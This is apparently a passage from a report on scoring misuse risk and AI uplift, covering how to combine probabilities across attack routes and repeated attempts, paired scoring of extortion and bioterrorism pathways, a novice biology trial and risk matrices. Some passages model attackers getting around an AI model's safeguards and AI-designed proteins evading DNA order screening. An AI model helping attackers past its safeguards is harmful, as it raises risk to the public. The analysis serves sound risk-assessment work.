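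The working group found a moderate risk that the disease would stay endemic where it was already present and a high risk that it would spread to new areas. In the European Union, it expected farms with even limited biosecurity to control an outbreak, but it found a moderate risk that the disease would become endemic among free-range pigs. EFSA later raised its rating of the risk that the disease was endemic in Georgia, Armenia and Russia from moderate to high. It said the risk had increased since 2010, so the revision isn't evidence that averaging had made the first score too low. Wieland and colleagues also report that working step by step helped the experts set aside their preconceptions about the final answer, a benefit that doesn't depend on either matrix.

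### When averaging is defensible

Averaging makes sense for factors that influence a step without deciding it, as in the plant-pest scheme described earlier. A very skilled group attacking a very well-defended firm may have a middling chance of spreading through its network, so it is reasonable for a matrix to combine one high and one low rating into "moderate". These inputs are ratings of conditions, not probabilities of events. Holt and colleagues likewise say that the ratings in their scheme are relative and usually have no numerical interpretation.

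The average stops working when one factor is extreme enough to determine the outcome by itself. If the firm keeps its important machines on unconnected networks, the group's skill may matter very little. Instead of using a matrix, an assessor can describe both factors in the question and ask experts for one probability, which is usually better because the experts can account for how the factors interact.

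An average is also right, and exactly so, when the attacker takes only one of several routes and the assessor knows how often attackers take each. Suppose the extortion group has time for one route and chooses the employee 60 per cent of the time. Its chance of getting in is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.26. The averaging matrix gives both routes equal weight, which would be correct only if the group were equally likely to choose either. A group that knows which route is better will always take it, so its chance is 0.3.

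### The union rule

When the attacker can try every route, the assessor needs the union rule, which gives the probability that at least one of two events occurs:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The last term is needed because adding the two probabilities double-counts the cases where both events occur. If they can't both occur, the term is zero. *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*, a paper on the philosophy of risk, describes two people betting on one roll of a die. One loses on a 6, which has a probability of 1/6. The other loses on a 5 or a 6, which can't both come up, so the probability of losing is 1/6 + 1/6, or 1/3.

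In the extortion example, both routes can work against the same firm. The rule gives 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.06 = 0.44. Calculating the chance that every route fails and subtracting it from 1 is often quicker and gives the same answer, 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. On the British scale, each route is "unlikely", but getting in by at least one of them is "moderately likely". A rule that returns one of the two input scores, or a value between them, cannot produce that result.

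The figure of 0.06 for both routes working assumes that the routes are statistically independent. Without that assumption, the probability that at least one route works can range from 0.3 to 0.5. It is 0.3 if the software route works only against firms where the employee route would also work, and 0.5 if the two never work against the same firm. The later steps have a combined probability of 0.1, so the probability of a ransom payment is between 0.03 and 0.05. Here the uncertainty about dependence is small compared with the uncertainty in most expert scores.

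Shared causes usually push the answer towards the lower end. Suppose half of all firms are careless, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.35 for the two routes, and the other half are careful, with 0.1 and 0.05. The averages are still 0.3 and 0.2. The chance of getting in is 0.675 at a careless firm and 0.145 at a careful one, which average to 0.41 instead of 0.44. The chance is lower because the second route tends to work where the first already does. A shared weakness has the opposite effect in a chain of required steps. It makes all the steps more likely to succeed together, which is why multiplying averages across a mixed group of actors gave too low an answer.

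An assessor should combine routes only once the route taken no longer affects the chances of later steps. In the example, the group has a 0.4 chance of spreading however it got in, so the routes can be combined at entry. If access through an employee gave the group better passwords and made spreading easier, the assessor would need to score spread separately for each route before applying the union rule.

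### Adding verbal scores

The union rule requires numerical probabilities, but many assessments describe likelihood only in words. Crotta, Chinchio and colleagues (2024), in *Pairwise summation as a method for the additive combination of probabilities*, observe that verbal methods for multiplying probabilities are well established but that there is no accepted method for cases where the union rule should apply. They propose pairwise summation, which is modelled on the union rule and adds verbal scores in pairs, so another way for an event to happen can raise the combined score.

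Crotta and colleagues tested pairwise summation on two verbal models and compared it with other published approaches through scenario analysis, changing the inputs to see how the output responded. The results of pairwise summation consistently appeared to follow the rules of probability more closely. The researchers acknowledge that formal validation was impossible because the models were verbal, and that the final score can only approximate the actual probability. The test therefore supports the method's logic but doesn't show that it predicts outbreaks better.

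Each verbal category covers a range of probabilities, so the union rule can give different results for the same pair of categories. On the British scale, routes at 0.3 and 0.2 are both "unlikely" and combine to 0.44, which is "moderately likely". Two routes at 0.12 are also both "unlikely", but they combine to about 0.23, which is still "unlikely". A fixed table can give only one answer for two "unlikely" routes, so it will be wrong in one of these cases.

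The problem is greatest at the bottom of the scale. If a table rates two "very unlikely" routes together as "very unlikely", applying it repeatedly gives twenty such routes the same rating, although twenty independent routes at 0.05 each have a 64 per cent chance of at least one success. If the table instead rates the pair as "unlikely", two routes at 0.001 each are put at 10 per cent or more, when the true figure is 0.2 per cent. When there are more than a few routes, it is better for an assessor to ask for numbers.

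### The worst factor and weighted factors

Some assessors don't combine scores and use only the factor whose estimate makes the harm most likely. For alternative routes, this gives the lower limit of the union rule. It is exact if the attacker can try only one route and picks the best, and close if one route is far better than the rest. The table compares it with averaging and with the union rule for independent routes.

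| Routes | Average | Worst factor | Union rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 and 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Ten routes at 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.65 |

When an attacker can try several routes in turn, taking the worst factor is never less accurate than averaging, but it can still miss most of the risk if there are many mediocre routes.

When several factors jointly shape a step, scoring the step by its worst factor may be misleading, because that factor may hardly matter. A firm with untrained staff but excellent separation between its machines would get a high score for spread solely because of the lack of training. Horigan and colleagues therefore recommend weighting each factor by how much it contributes.

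Experts can set weights by pairwise comparison, in which they take two factors at a time and say how much more important one is than the other. *Spatial multi-criteria decision analysis to predict suitability for African swine fever endemicity* uses a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). With only two factors, a judgement of 3 gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the group's skill has a weight of 0.75 and a rating of 4 out of 5, and the weakness of the firm's defences has a weight of 0.25 and a rating of 2, the weighted score is 3.5.

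The weights are judgements, sometimes made by one person. In that study, the lead author made all the comparisons, though he gave a range for each. Wieland (2023), in *Proxy driven approach to assess risk of African Swine Fever introduction*, instead asked experts at a workshop to compare the factors. Direct data on the illegal imports it studied are scarce, so the factors were proxies, which are quantities with available data that stand in for ones the assessor can't measure. A misuse assessor also uses a proxy when the number of known criminal groups stands in for the number of attempts.

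A matrix can also weight its two inputs unequally. Holt and colleagues built several that do, including one that combines a pest's entry into a country with its establishment there. The result equals the establishment rating if entry is rated higher, but lies between the two ratings, rounded down, if establishment is rated higher. "Low" entry and "high" establishment therefore give "moderate". A result above the entry rating may match how assessors think about relative ratings, but it would be impossible if the ratings were probabilities, because a pest can't establish itself more often than it enters.

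Weights don't belong in the union rule. A route's probability already reflects how much the route contributes, and a weighted average of the routes' probabilities can never exceed the highest of them.

### Repeated attempts

Repeated attempts follow the same arithmetic as alternative routes, except that each attempt may have the same probability. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and n attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

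P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The extortion attack has a 0.044 chance of success against one firm. In a year's campaign against 50 firms, the chance of at least one payment is 1 − 0.956⁵⁰, or about 0.89, and it passes one half at the 16th attempt. On the British scale, a single attempt is "very unlikely" to succeed, while the campaign is "likely" to produce a payment. Both descriptions are correct, but a reader who isn't told that "very unlikely" refers to one attempt could easily take it for the yearly risk.

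Once P is close to 1, it barely changes as the expected harm grows. Going from 50 attempts to 500 raises the expected number of payments from 2.2 to 22, but raises P only from 0.89 to almost exactly 1. The expected number is more useful for common crimes such as extortion, but for a catastrophe that would be terrible even once, decision-makers often want to know P.

Animal-health assessors face the same issue with imports, where n is the number of animals or products. According to Snary (2023), a set of general tools for estimating the risk of importing exotic diseases all used this model for entry. Horigan and colleagues found that verbal assessments frequently score the risk per animal or per product, which leaves out volume, and that the international guidance says to account for volume but does not explain how. In the assessment of bird flu in wild birds mentioned earlier, the yearly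 probability for an individual bird was never above "low", but the overall risk was high for a few species because so many birds migrate.

The number of attempts may also be larger than recorded. Horigan and colleagues describe a study of live amphibians entering the United Kingdom, where monitoring was imprecise and the undeclared trade was large enough to make the arrival of a fungal disease very likely. Undetected misuse attempts could change an assessment in the same way, even if the score for a single attempt were right.

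### Volume and verbal scores

Kelly, Kosmider and colleagues (2018), in *Qualitative import risk assessment*, show why a combination matrix can't account for volume. The formula for the chance that all n items are clean raises 1 − p, the chance that one item is clean, to the power n. Under the lowest-score rule, combining a score with itself returns the same score, so the chance that every item is clean stays at 1 − p and the chance that at least one is infected stays at p, however many items there are. The rule understates the risk here, although it overstates it for a chain of required steps.

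Their alternative is a contour plot, a chart with p on one axis and n on the other. Lines across it mark where P passes from one verbal level to the next. To draw them, Kelly and colleagues had to give each level numerical bounds, and they used a scale on which "very low" means less than 1 in 10,000. "Low", "medium" and "high" each cover a factor of ten above that, and "very high" starts at 1 in 10. If U is the upper bound of a level, P moves above it when

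n > ln(1 − U) / ln(1 − p),

where ln is the natural logarithm. A single extortion attempt, at 0.044, is "high" on this scale. With U = 0.1, the formula gives 2.3, so the third attempt takes the campaign into "very high".

The plot is less informative when the assessor can describe p only in words. Kelly and colleagues plot "very low" as everything from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 10,000. With a million imports, P runs from about 1 in 10,000 to almost 1 across that range. They rate the middle of the range "medium", but their own formula gives a P of 0.095 when p is 1 in 10 million, which is near the top of "high". At that volume, knowing only that p is "very low" tells the assessor almost nothing about the yearly risk.

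When the plot was applied to an earlier assessment of whether henipavirus, a virus carried by fruit bats, would enter the United Kingdom, it raised the overall score for 11 of the 15 combinations of import and region and lowered none. Fruit from one region went from "low" to "very high" because the country imported nearly 39,000 units a year. The original assessors had also rated the overall risk from 22 imported bats as "negligible", which is lower than the "very low" they gave each bat. That can't be right, because a group is at least as likely to include an infected bat as any one of its members is to be infected. Fruit remained the riskiest import under both methods, so the change matters more for judging whether a risk is acceptable than for finding the worst pathway.

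Seven of the 11 increases began with an individual probability of "negligible" and depend on treating that word as a very small number instead of zero. Kelly and colleagues admit that their cut-off is disputable. The original assessment treated the overall risk as negligible whenever the individual risk was. For misuse, that shortcut is safe only if "negligible" has a stated upper limit and the assessor has multiplied that limit by a plausible number of attempts.

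### When attempts share a cause or people learn

The figure of 0.89 assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose instead that all 50 rely on the same software flaw, and that there is an even chance that the maker has already fixed it. If the flaw is still there, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.088. If it has been fixed, they all fail. The average probability of success per attempt is still 0.044 and the expected number of payments is still 2.2, but the chance of at least one payment falls to about 0.50. There are no payments if the flaw has been fixed, and an average of 4.4 if it hasn't.

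An AI model's safeguards could act as a shared cause of this kind. If every attempt depends on the same model, all of them lose its help while the safeguards hold, and all may regain it if someone finds and shares a way around the safeguards. Treating the attempts as independent would then overstate the chance of at least one success and understate the chance of many successes.

Uncertainty about p has the same effect as a shared cause, because an error in an expert's estimate applies to every attempt. Suppose two equally credible experts put p at 0.008 and 0.08, which average to 0.044. Over 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 0.33 using the first estimate and 0.98 using the second, an average of 0.66. Averaging the estimates of p first gives 0.89 instead. The assessor should therefore calculate the chance of success over all attempts separately for each expert before pooling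 the results.

Learning changes p from one attempt to the next. If defenders work out the group's method after ten attempts and cut the group's chance of success to 0.01 for the remaining 40, the chance of at least one payment in the year falls from 0.89 to 0.57. If the group learns faster than the defenders and raises its chance of success to 0.08, the chance of at least one payment rises to 0.98. An assessor who expects learning can replace (1 − p)ⁿ with the product of each attempt's chance of failure, given that all earlier attempts failed.

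That assumption can matter even when nobody learns anything. In the example of the shared software flaw, 20 failures in a row would be strong evidence that the maker had fixed it, and the chance of success on the next attempt would drop from 0.044 to about 0.012. Experts who score a campaign should therefore give probabilities for both the first attempt and a late one, and the question about the late attempt should include the outcomes of the earlier ones.

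## Scoring what AI adds

### Scoring the pathway twice

So far, the group in the extortion example has worked without AI. To estimate what AI adds, an assessor scores every step a second time, assuming the group can use a particular AI system, and compares the two results. Everything else has to stay the same, including the target, the period and what counts as success. If the experts picture a weaker firm the second time, part of the difference will be due to the firm's weakness rather than the AI system.

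AI can change yearly harm through four factors: the number of actors, the attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the severity of a success. Suppose 10 groups each attack 50 firms a year, succeed 4.4 per cent of the time and collect $100,000 per success. They take $2.2 million a year. If AI raises their success rate to 6.6 per cent and saves them enough time to attack 75 firms each, they take $4.95 million.

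The order in which the assessor applies the two changes determines how much of the extra $2.75 million is attributed to better attacks and how much to more attacks. If the success rate rises first, it adds $1.1 million and the extra attempts add $1.65 million. In the opposite order, the two figures swap. Reporting a separate ratio for each factor is clearer because each change multiplies the total by 1.5 in either order, and together they multiply it by 2.25.

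AI help at one step can also lower the correct score for a later step. In the earlier example of 1,000 skilled and 9,000 unskilled actors, suppose AI raises the unskilled actors' chance of passing the first step from 0.1 to 0.5 and changes nothing else.

| Probability of passing | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Step 2, given step 1 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Step 3, given steps 1 and 2 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
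| All three | 0.074 | 0.077 |

AI triples the chance of passing the first step but raises the chance of completing the attack by only about 5 per cent, because most of the extra people who get through fail later. An assessor who changed only the first score would get 0.54 × 0.50 × 0.82, or 0.22, and wrongly conclude that AI had tripled the risk. Experts therefore have to rescore every step, including those where AI offers no help.

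### Uplift that verbal scores hide

Suppose AI raises the extortion group's chance of spreading through a network from 0.4 to 0.6 and leaves the other steps unchanged. The probability that the whole attack succeeds rises by half, from 0.044 to 0.066, and the average number of payments from a campaign against 50 firms rises from 2.2 to 3.3. But the ratings on the British scale stay the same, so someone who saw only the words would conclude that AI makes no difference. With or without AI, spread is "moderately likely", and the whole attack is "very unlikely" if the assessor multiplies the probabilities or "moderately likely" under the lowest-score rule.

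Much larger changes can disappear in the same way. If AI raised four steps from 0.35 to 0.65 each, all four would still be "moderately likely", but the chance of completing them all would rise nearly twelvefold, from 0.015 to 0.18. A trivial change can also look important, because an increase from 0.32 to 0.34 moves a step up a category.

Under the lowest-score rule, AI help raises the combined score only if it raises every step that has the lowest score. In Walsh's six-step biological chain, creating the pathogen and testing it are both "low", and dispersal is "medium". With the values used earlier (0.1 for "low", 0.5 for "medium" and 0.9 for "high"), raising dispersal to "high" nearly doubles the chance of success, but the combined score remains "low". Raising either creation or testing alone to "medium" multiplies the chance by five, but the combined score remains "low" because the other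 step is still "low".

An assessor doing a paired assessment therefore needs numbers, or at least a direct question about the change, such as "How many times more often would the group succeed at this step with the AI system than without it?"

### From hacking puzzles to a step score

Experts who score the AI version need to know what the system can do, and they usually learn this from tests. The March 2025 malware study by Murray and colleagues was an early attempt to turn test results into a probability for one step. The researchers used five hacking puzzles from Cybench, a set of 40 that lists how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. The times for those five ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours.

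The study's baseline gave a criminal group a 25 per cent chance of creating working malware without AI. The experts put that chance at 30 to 35 per cent with the models of the time, and at 40 to 65 per cent with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. If nothing else in the attack changed, its overall probability would rise by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 in the first case and 1.6 to 2.6 in the second.

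Models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reliably solved most puzzles that had taken the fastest team up to about half an hour, but few harder ones. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so the range of 30 to 35 per cent is out of date. The higher range still applies to any model that can solve the hardest puzzles, but the scale goes no higher, so two models that solve every puzzle would get the same step score even if one were far better at real attacks.

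Deriving the step score from the puzzles also required several inferences. One was that solving tidy puzzles predicts success at writing working malware, which the two groups of experts disagreed about. Another was the baseline, which came from forecasters in a separate study rather than from crime records. If AI adds 10 percentage points to a baseline success rate of 25 per cent, the attack becomes 1.4 times as likely, but if the true baseline is 10 per cent, it becomes twice as likely.

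The experts also had to assume that the criminals could already get the model to cooperate, so the score does not account for the model's safeguards. Suppose a group succeeds 25 per cent of the time without the model and 50 per cent with it, but only 40 per cent of groups get past the safeguards. The average success rate is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.25, or 35 per cent. The uplift is 10 percentage points, whereas the experts' answers would imply 25.

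Murray and colleagues conclude that more puzzles of this kind would not help much, and that researchers should build tests closer to the real task. One such test is a cyber range, a practice network on which an AI system tries to carry out an attack from start to finish. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, uses one with 32 steps. If a run has to pass each step before it can try the next, the assessor can estimate the conditional probability of passing a step directly, by dividing the number of runs that passed it by the number that reached it.

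The average number of steps completed is less useful for this purpose. A model that averages 16 of 32 steps might stop at step 16 every time and never finish, or it might finish half of its runs and fail at the first step in the rest. Late steps also produce little data because fewer runs reach them. If 3 of 10 runs reach step 25 and all 3 pass it, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the pass rate at that step is about 29 to 100 per cent.

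A range that tests an AI system working alone is most informative about criminals with no skill of their own and about how many attacks one group could run at once. It doesn't measure how much the system would help a skilled intruder, which an assessor needs to know for the spread step in the extortion example. If nobody is defending the range's network, the attack will also look easier than it would be against a firm that monitors its systems.

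### A paired model of a biological attack

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives the most developed public example of paired scoring for biological misuse. It covers one scenario, in which one to five people, not directed by a state or a terrorist organisation, release an engineered virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The model multiplies six factors, with separate estimates for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and everyone else. Table cells with three figures list them in that order.

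| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| People with the education and money to try | 150,000; 20 million; 200 million | Unchanged |
| Share who could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20%; 1%; 0.1% | 40%; 11%; 1% |
| Share of those who would overcome practical obstacles | 67%; 26%; 26% | Unchanged |
| People per million who would try in a year | 0.3; 0.03; 0.01 | 0.3; 0.06; 0.02 |
| Chance that a release starts an epidemic | 20% | Unchanged |
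| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | Unchanged |

The AI column describes a hypothetical system that passes two tests. In a randomised trial, it must raise by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a known virus within three months. It must also help graduates write an attack plan that a panel of security experts rates at 7 out of 9. The rating scale comes from an earlier RAND study, in which teams using only the internet averaged 3.5 and the language models of the time did not measurably change the risk of an attack. The second test assumes that highly rated plans would also work, because the panel judges only the document.

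Righetti estimates that such a system would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 2,000 figure is the median of many simulations. Multiplying the 0.15 per cent chance by the average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic gives 3,750, because rare, very large epidemics raise that average. Expected deaths are an average, so the published figures probably understate them.

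Changing one row of the table at a time shows where the increase comes from. The figures below use the best guesses in the table, so they differ slightly from the simulation results.

| What AI changes | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.16% |
| Number of people who try | 0.20% |
| Laboratory success | 0.69% |
| Both | 1.14% |

The two changes add 0.04 and 0.53 percentage points separately, but 0.98 together. About two-fifths of the increase therefore occurs only when more people try and are also more likely to succeed. Righetti doubled the rate of attempts among both graduates and everyone else, reasoning that more people might try if they knew AI had made success much more likely, an effect that no test of an AI model measures.

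AI also changes where the risk comes from. In the baseline, people with doctorates account for about three-quarters of it. With AI, their share falls to about a fifth, and science graduates account for about 60 per cent. The result therefore depends heavily on how much AI helps non-specialists.

The share who overcome practical obstacles stays the same, even though the system is partly defined by its skill at planning, because Righetti assumes that two effects roughly cancel. AI would help with planning, but it would also get less capable people through the laboratory stage, and they would be more likely to fail afterwards, as in the example of the 10,000 actors.

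The original tables label this row as the share who would be stopped, but the definition and the arithmetic treat it as the share who succeed. For science graduates, the figure is 50 per cent in the text, 33 per cent in the summary table and 26 per cent in the main tables. Using 50 per cent for everyone without a doctorate would raise the AI result from 1.14 per cent to about 2 per cent a year.

The number of people who would try is one of the least certain inputs. Righetti estimated about 0.01 attempts per million people a year from past plots, and about 0.1 from a comparison with attempts to assassinate American presidents. He settled on 0.03 for science graduates, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3.

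With this uncertainty, the yearly chance of an epidemic has a 90 per cent range of 0.02 to 1.4 per cent without AI, and 0.15 to 13 per cent with it. The overlap between these ranges does not make the increase doubtful, because if attempts are ten times as common as he assumed, both results rise tenfold and the ratio between them stays the same. It is better to calculate the ratio within each simulation, or for each expert, and report the range of those ratios.

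A second scenario adds a system that can identify more dangerous viruses. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only from about 1 to 1.3 per cent, but expected deaths reach 52,000 a year, mainly because the assumed deaths per epidemic rise from 2.5 million to 10 million.

Six specialists and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate was a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent a year, close to the model's original estimate. They had first read a draft with Righetti's reasoning, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be. Righetti acknowledges that the model relies heavily on subjective judgement, covers only one kind of attack, and assumes no new safeguards in its AI figures. He also thinks some of the uncertainty may be impossible to remove.

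### What happened when novices tried

One input to such a model can be measured, and a randomised trial has tried to measure it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models, while the other 77 could also use the leading models of mid-2025, with their safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. Righetti was one of the trial's senior authors.

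Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person doesn't show that AI was a hindrance or that it was useless. The ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the internet group's has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40 per cent in the AI group and 19 per cent in the internet group. With so few completions, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

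The AI group did better on smaller measures of progress. It had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, more of its members got through. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without. Hong and colleagues pooled results from all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the comparison they had planned.

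An assessor using these results should enter the whole interval, because the lack of a significant difference doesn't rule out uplift and the ratio of 1.4 is uncertain. The ratio also can't apply to every step, because multiplying an 80 per cent success rate by 1.4 gives 112 per cent.

The assessor also should not multiply the chain by 1.4 once for each task. Over three tasks, that would make success about 2.9 times as likely, using the unrounded estimate of 1.42. In the same statistical model, the estimated ratio for completing all three core tasks was only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. One likely reason is that people who succeed at one task tend to succeed at the others, so helping more people past an easy task may add few who complete all three.

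A ratio of 1.32 would raise the internet group's 6.6 per cent success rate by about 2 percentage points, and the top of the interval would raise it by about 9. Both are below the 10 points in Righetti's definition, even though the trial's tasks were simpler than a real project. A weakness of any threshold stated in percentage points is that the same increase can be a very different relative change, depending on the baseline. A 10-point increase makes success 11 times as likely from a baseline of 1 per cent, but only 2.5 times as likely from 6.6 per cent. Righetti's roughly sevenfold rise in yearly risk therefore depends heavily on his 1 per cent baseline. The trial doesn't show that this baseline is wrong, because it measured an easier version of the work.

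The trial also provides a rare check on expert judgement of AI uplift in biology. Before the results came in, specialists and forecasters predicted completion rates of 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without, so they expected AI to more than double the chance of success. Both predictions were too high. One trial with nine successes can't show how far off experts usually are, but it is a reason to treat their uplift scores with caution when the only other evidence is a model's performance on written tests.

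Several things may explain why strong test results didn't carry over to the laboratory. Experts write the test questions, and a novice may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, although more practice with AI might still have helped.

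The results cover only part of a pathway. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project through. In Righetti's terms, the trial measured laboratory success but not practical obstacles or the number of people who would try. The models tested are also more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because newer models, better tools or more experienced users could increase the uplift.

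### Scoring biological AI tools

Some assessments score AI tools instead of pathways. Biologists use specialised AI tools to design proteins or predict how a virus will mutate, and some of these tools could help an attacker. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes an index built by the research institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The researchers found 1,131 tools and chose 57 advanced ones from eight categories. They scored each tool on its misuse-relevant capabilities and on its maturity and availability, then combined these into a composite score.

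The index recommends action on 13 of the 57 tools (23 per cent) and suggests considering it for another 26 per cent. More than 60 per cent of the 13 are open source, so nobody can recall the copies already in circulation. The 23 per cent figure doesn't apply to all 1,131 tools, because the researchers chose the 57 from those that might be at the frontier. Outsiders also can't check individual scores because, as Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, the index does not disclose which tools it assessed.

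How a scheme treats an AI system's maturity should depend on the harm the scheme is meant to measure. *Biosecurity Risk Assessment for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Synthetic Biology* (De Haro, 2024) rates uses of AI by application, maturity and degree of automation, then places the risk on a grid of likelihood and consequence. It rates new, unproven systems as "high" risk and established ones as "low", partly because new systems are less predictable. That makes sense for accidents, but a reliable tool is usually more dangerous for deliberate misuse than one that often fails.

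A score based on capability and access leaves most of the pathway unscored. The RAND Europe index maps tools to stages of a risk chain, but its composite score does not include the chance that someone wants to cause harm, obtains the materials, succeeds in the laboratory and releases the result. In Righetti's model, a tool for designing or selecting viruses would mainly affect the chance that a release starts an epidemic and the number of deaths. The score would not estimate the other four factors, so even a top rating is not a probability of attack. The score can identify tools that deserve closer testing.

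A design can be far from a working product. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which AI-designed proteins got past the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. The designs were not active enough in laboratory tests, and the software could be patched. An assessor who scored only the designs' success against the software would have overestimated the threat.

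Hanke and colleagues also want reviewers to assess some tools before anyone builds them, when sensitive data can still be left out of the training set. They note that the RAND Europe index was designed for finished tools and that nobody has established how well it works before a tool is built. Their proposed review would combine a risk score and a benefit score into one assessment. If reviewers subtracted one score from the other, a tool with great risks and great benefits could get the same result as a tool with little of either, so reviewers should publish both scores.

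RAND is following the index with a project to monitor such tools, described in *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. According to Zakaria, the project will include repeated assessments and a misuse risk calculator. She also warns that the risk changes when someone connects a biological tool to a general-purpose AI system that can plan and reason. A novice might then be able to use a design tool that previously only a specialist could operate. The tool's capability score would stay the same because the tool itself had not changed, so to detect the added risk, an assessor has to score the pathway with all the AI systems the actor could use together.

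## Choosing between verbal categories and numbers

### The case against ranked categories

In the extortion example, AI help made an attack 50 per cent more likely to succeed without changing any verbal score. Critics of risk matrices think such failures are inherent in the method. A risk matrix is a grid that assigns a level of risk to each combination of likelihood and severity. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists 24 problems with these grids, from ambiguous categories to neglect of uncertainty, and recommends replacing them with numerical methods.

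Much of the criticism of verbal categories concerns the kind of scale they form. "Low", "medium" and "high" make an ordinal scale, which gives an order but not the distances between levels. Places in a race are also ordinal, since second and third may finish a second or a minute apart. Krisper explains that an ordinal scale allows only comparisons. Multiplication needs a scale with a true zero and equal units, such as weight or probability.

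Assessors often multiply ranks anyway. Braband (2016), in *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4*, examines a 2015 draft of a security standard for industrial control systems. The draft's sample grid ranks likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies the ranks to get a risk score. The draft treats a score of 4 as tolerable, without giving a reason, and uses a formula to convert higher scores into required levels of protection, so a score of 8 requires level 1 and a score of 9 requires level 2. Braband asks what "B times C" would mean if the ranks were letters instead of numbers.

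The draft doesn't specify how much worse each rank is than the one below. Suppose each rank is ten times the one below, with likelihood running from 0.01 to 100 per cent a year and impact from $10,000 to $100 million.

| Likelihood | Impact | Score | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 (0.01%) | Rank 5 ($100 million) | 5 | $10,000 |
| Rank 2 (0.1%) | Rank 3 ($1 million) | 6 | $1,000 |
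| Rank 2 (0.1%) | Rank 4 ($10 million) | 8 | $10,000 |
| Rank 3 (1%) | Rank 3 ($1 million) | 9 | $10,000 |

Multiplying the ranks gives scores of 5, 8 and 9 to three threats with the same expected loss, and a 6 to a threat with a tenth of that loss. Adding the ranks would have worked here because each rank stands for a power of ten, but it would fail on some other scales. Nobody can tell which operation is right unless the ranks are tied to numbers.

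The distortion grows when assessors multiply more ranks. Engineers who study how products fail often multiply a severity rank by ranks for other factors, such as how easy the fault is to detect. Braband shows that, on typical scales for this method, two scenarios with the same score can differ in actual risk by a factor of almost 1,000.

Wide categories cause errors even when nobody does arithmetic with them. Krisper repeats an example from *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, an influential critique by the risk analyst Anthony Cox. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both leaks would arguably get the top frequency rating. The small leak's severity is negligible, so the matrix rates its risk "medium", while the large one gets "high". But the small leak happens 840 times a week and loses 52.5 pounds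 of fuel, more than five times as much as the large one. The matrix ranks them in the wrong order because its top frequency category covers both one leak a week and 840.

Krisper also cites Cox's finding that a matrix can do worse than random guessing when severity tends to fall as likelihood rises. That pattern is plausible in misuse, where the most harmful attacks are often the hardest to complete. Suppose a simple matrix classes likelihoods above 50 per cent and losses above $500,000 as high. It rates an attack "medium" if one of the two is high and "low" if neither is.

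| Attack | Likelihood | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | $50,000 | Medium | $35,000 |
| B | 40% | $350,000 | Low | $140,000 |
| C | 5% | $700,000 | Medium | $35,000 |

An assessor who trusted the ratings would deal with A and C first, although B has four times the expected loss of either. Choosing at random between B and either of the others would be right half the time, so the ratings are worse than chance for these comparisons.

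Multiplied ranks also look more precise than they are. The draft standard's scores run from 1 to 25, but only 14 values can occur, and each comes from two rough judgements. Small differences in judgement can have large consequences. Krisper describes a car-safety standard whose examples put situations that arise "a few times a year" in one category and those that arise "once a month or more often" in the next. A situation that arises six times a year could go in either. Krisper estimates that moving a borderline case down one category can halve the effort of developing the product safely.

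### The reply from practitioners

Braband, who works on railway technology at Siemens, criticizes the draft but would keep the matrix. He wants assessors to stop multiplying and use the matrix only to sort threats. They would place each threat in a cell, decide which protections are too weak, strengthen those, and place the threat again. He thinks that calculating security risks is so complex that assessors should avoid it, and that a formula lets them skip thinking about the security problem.

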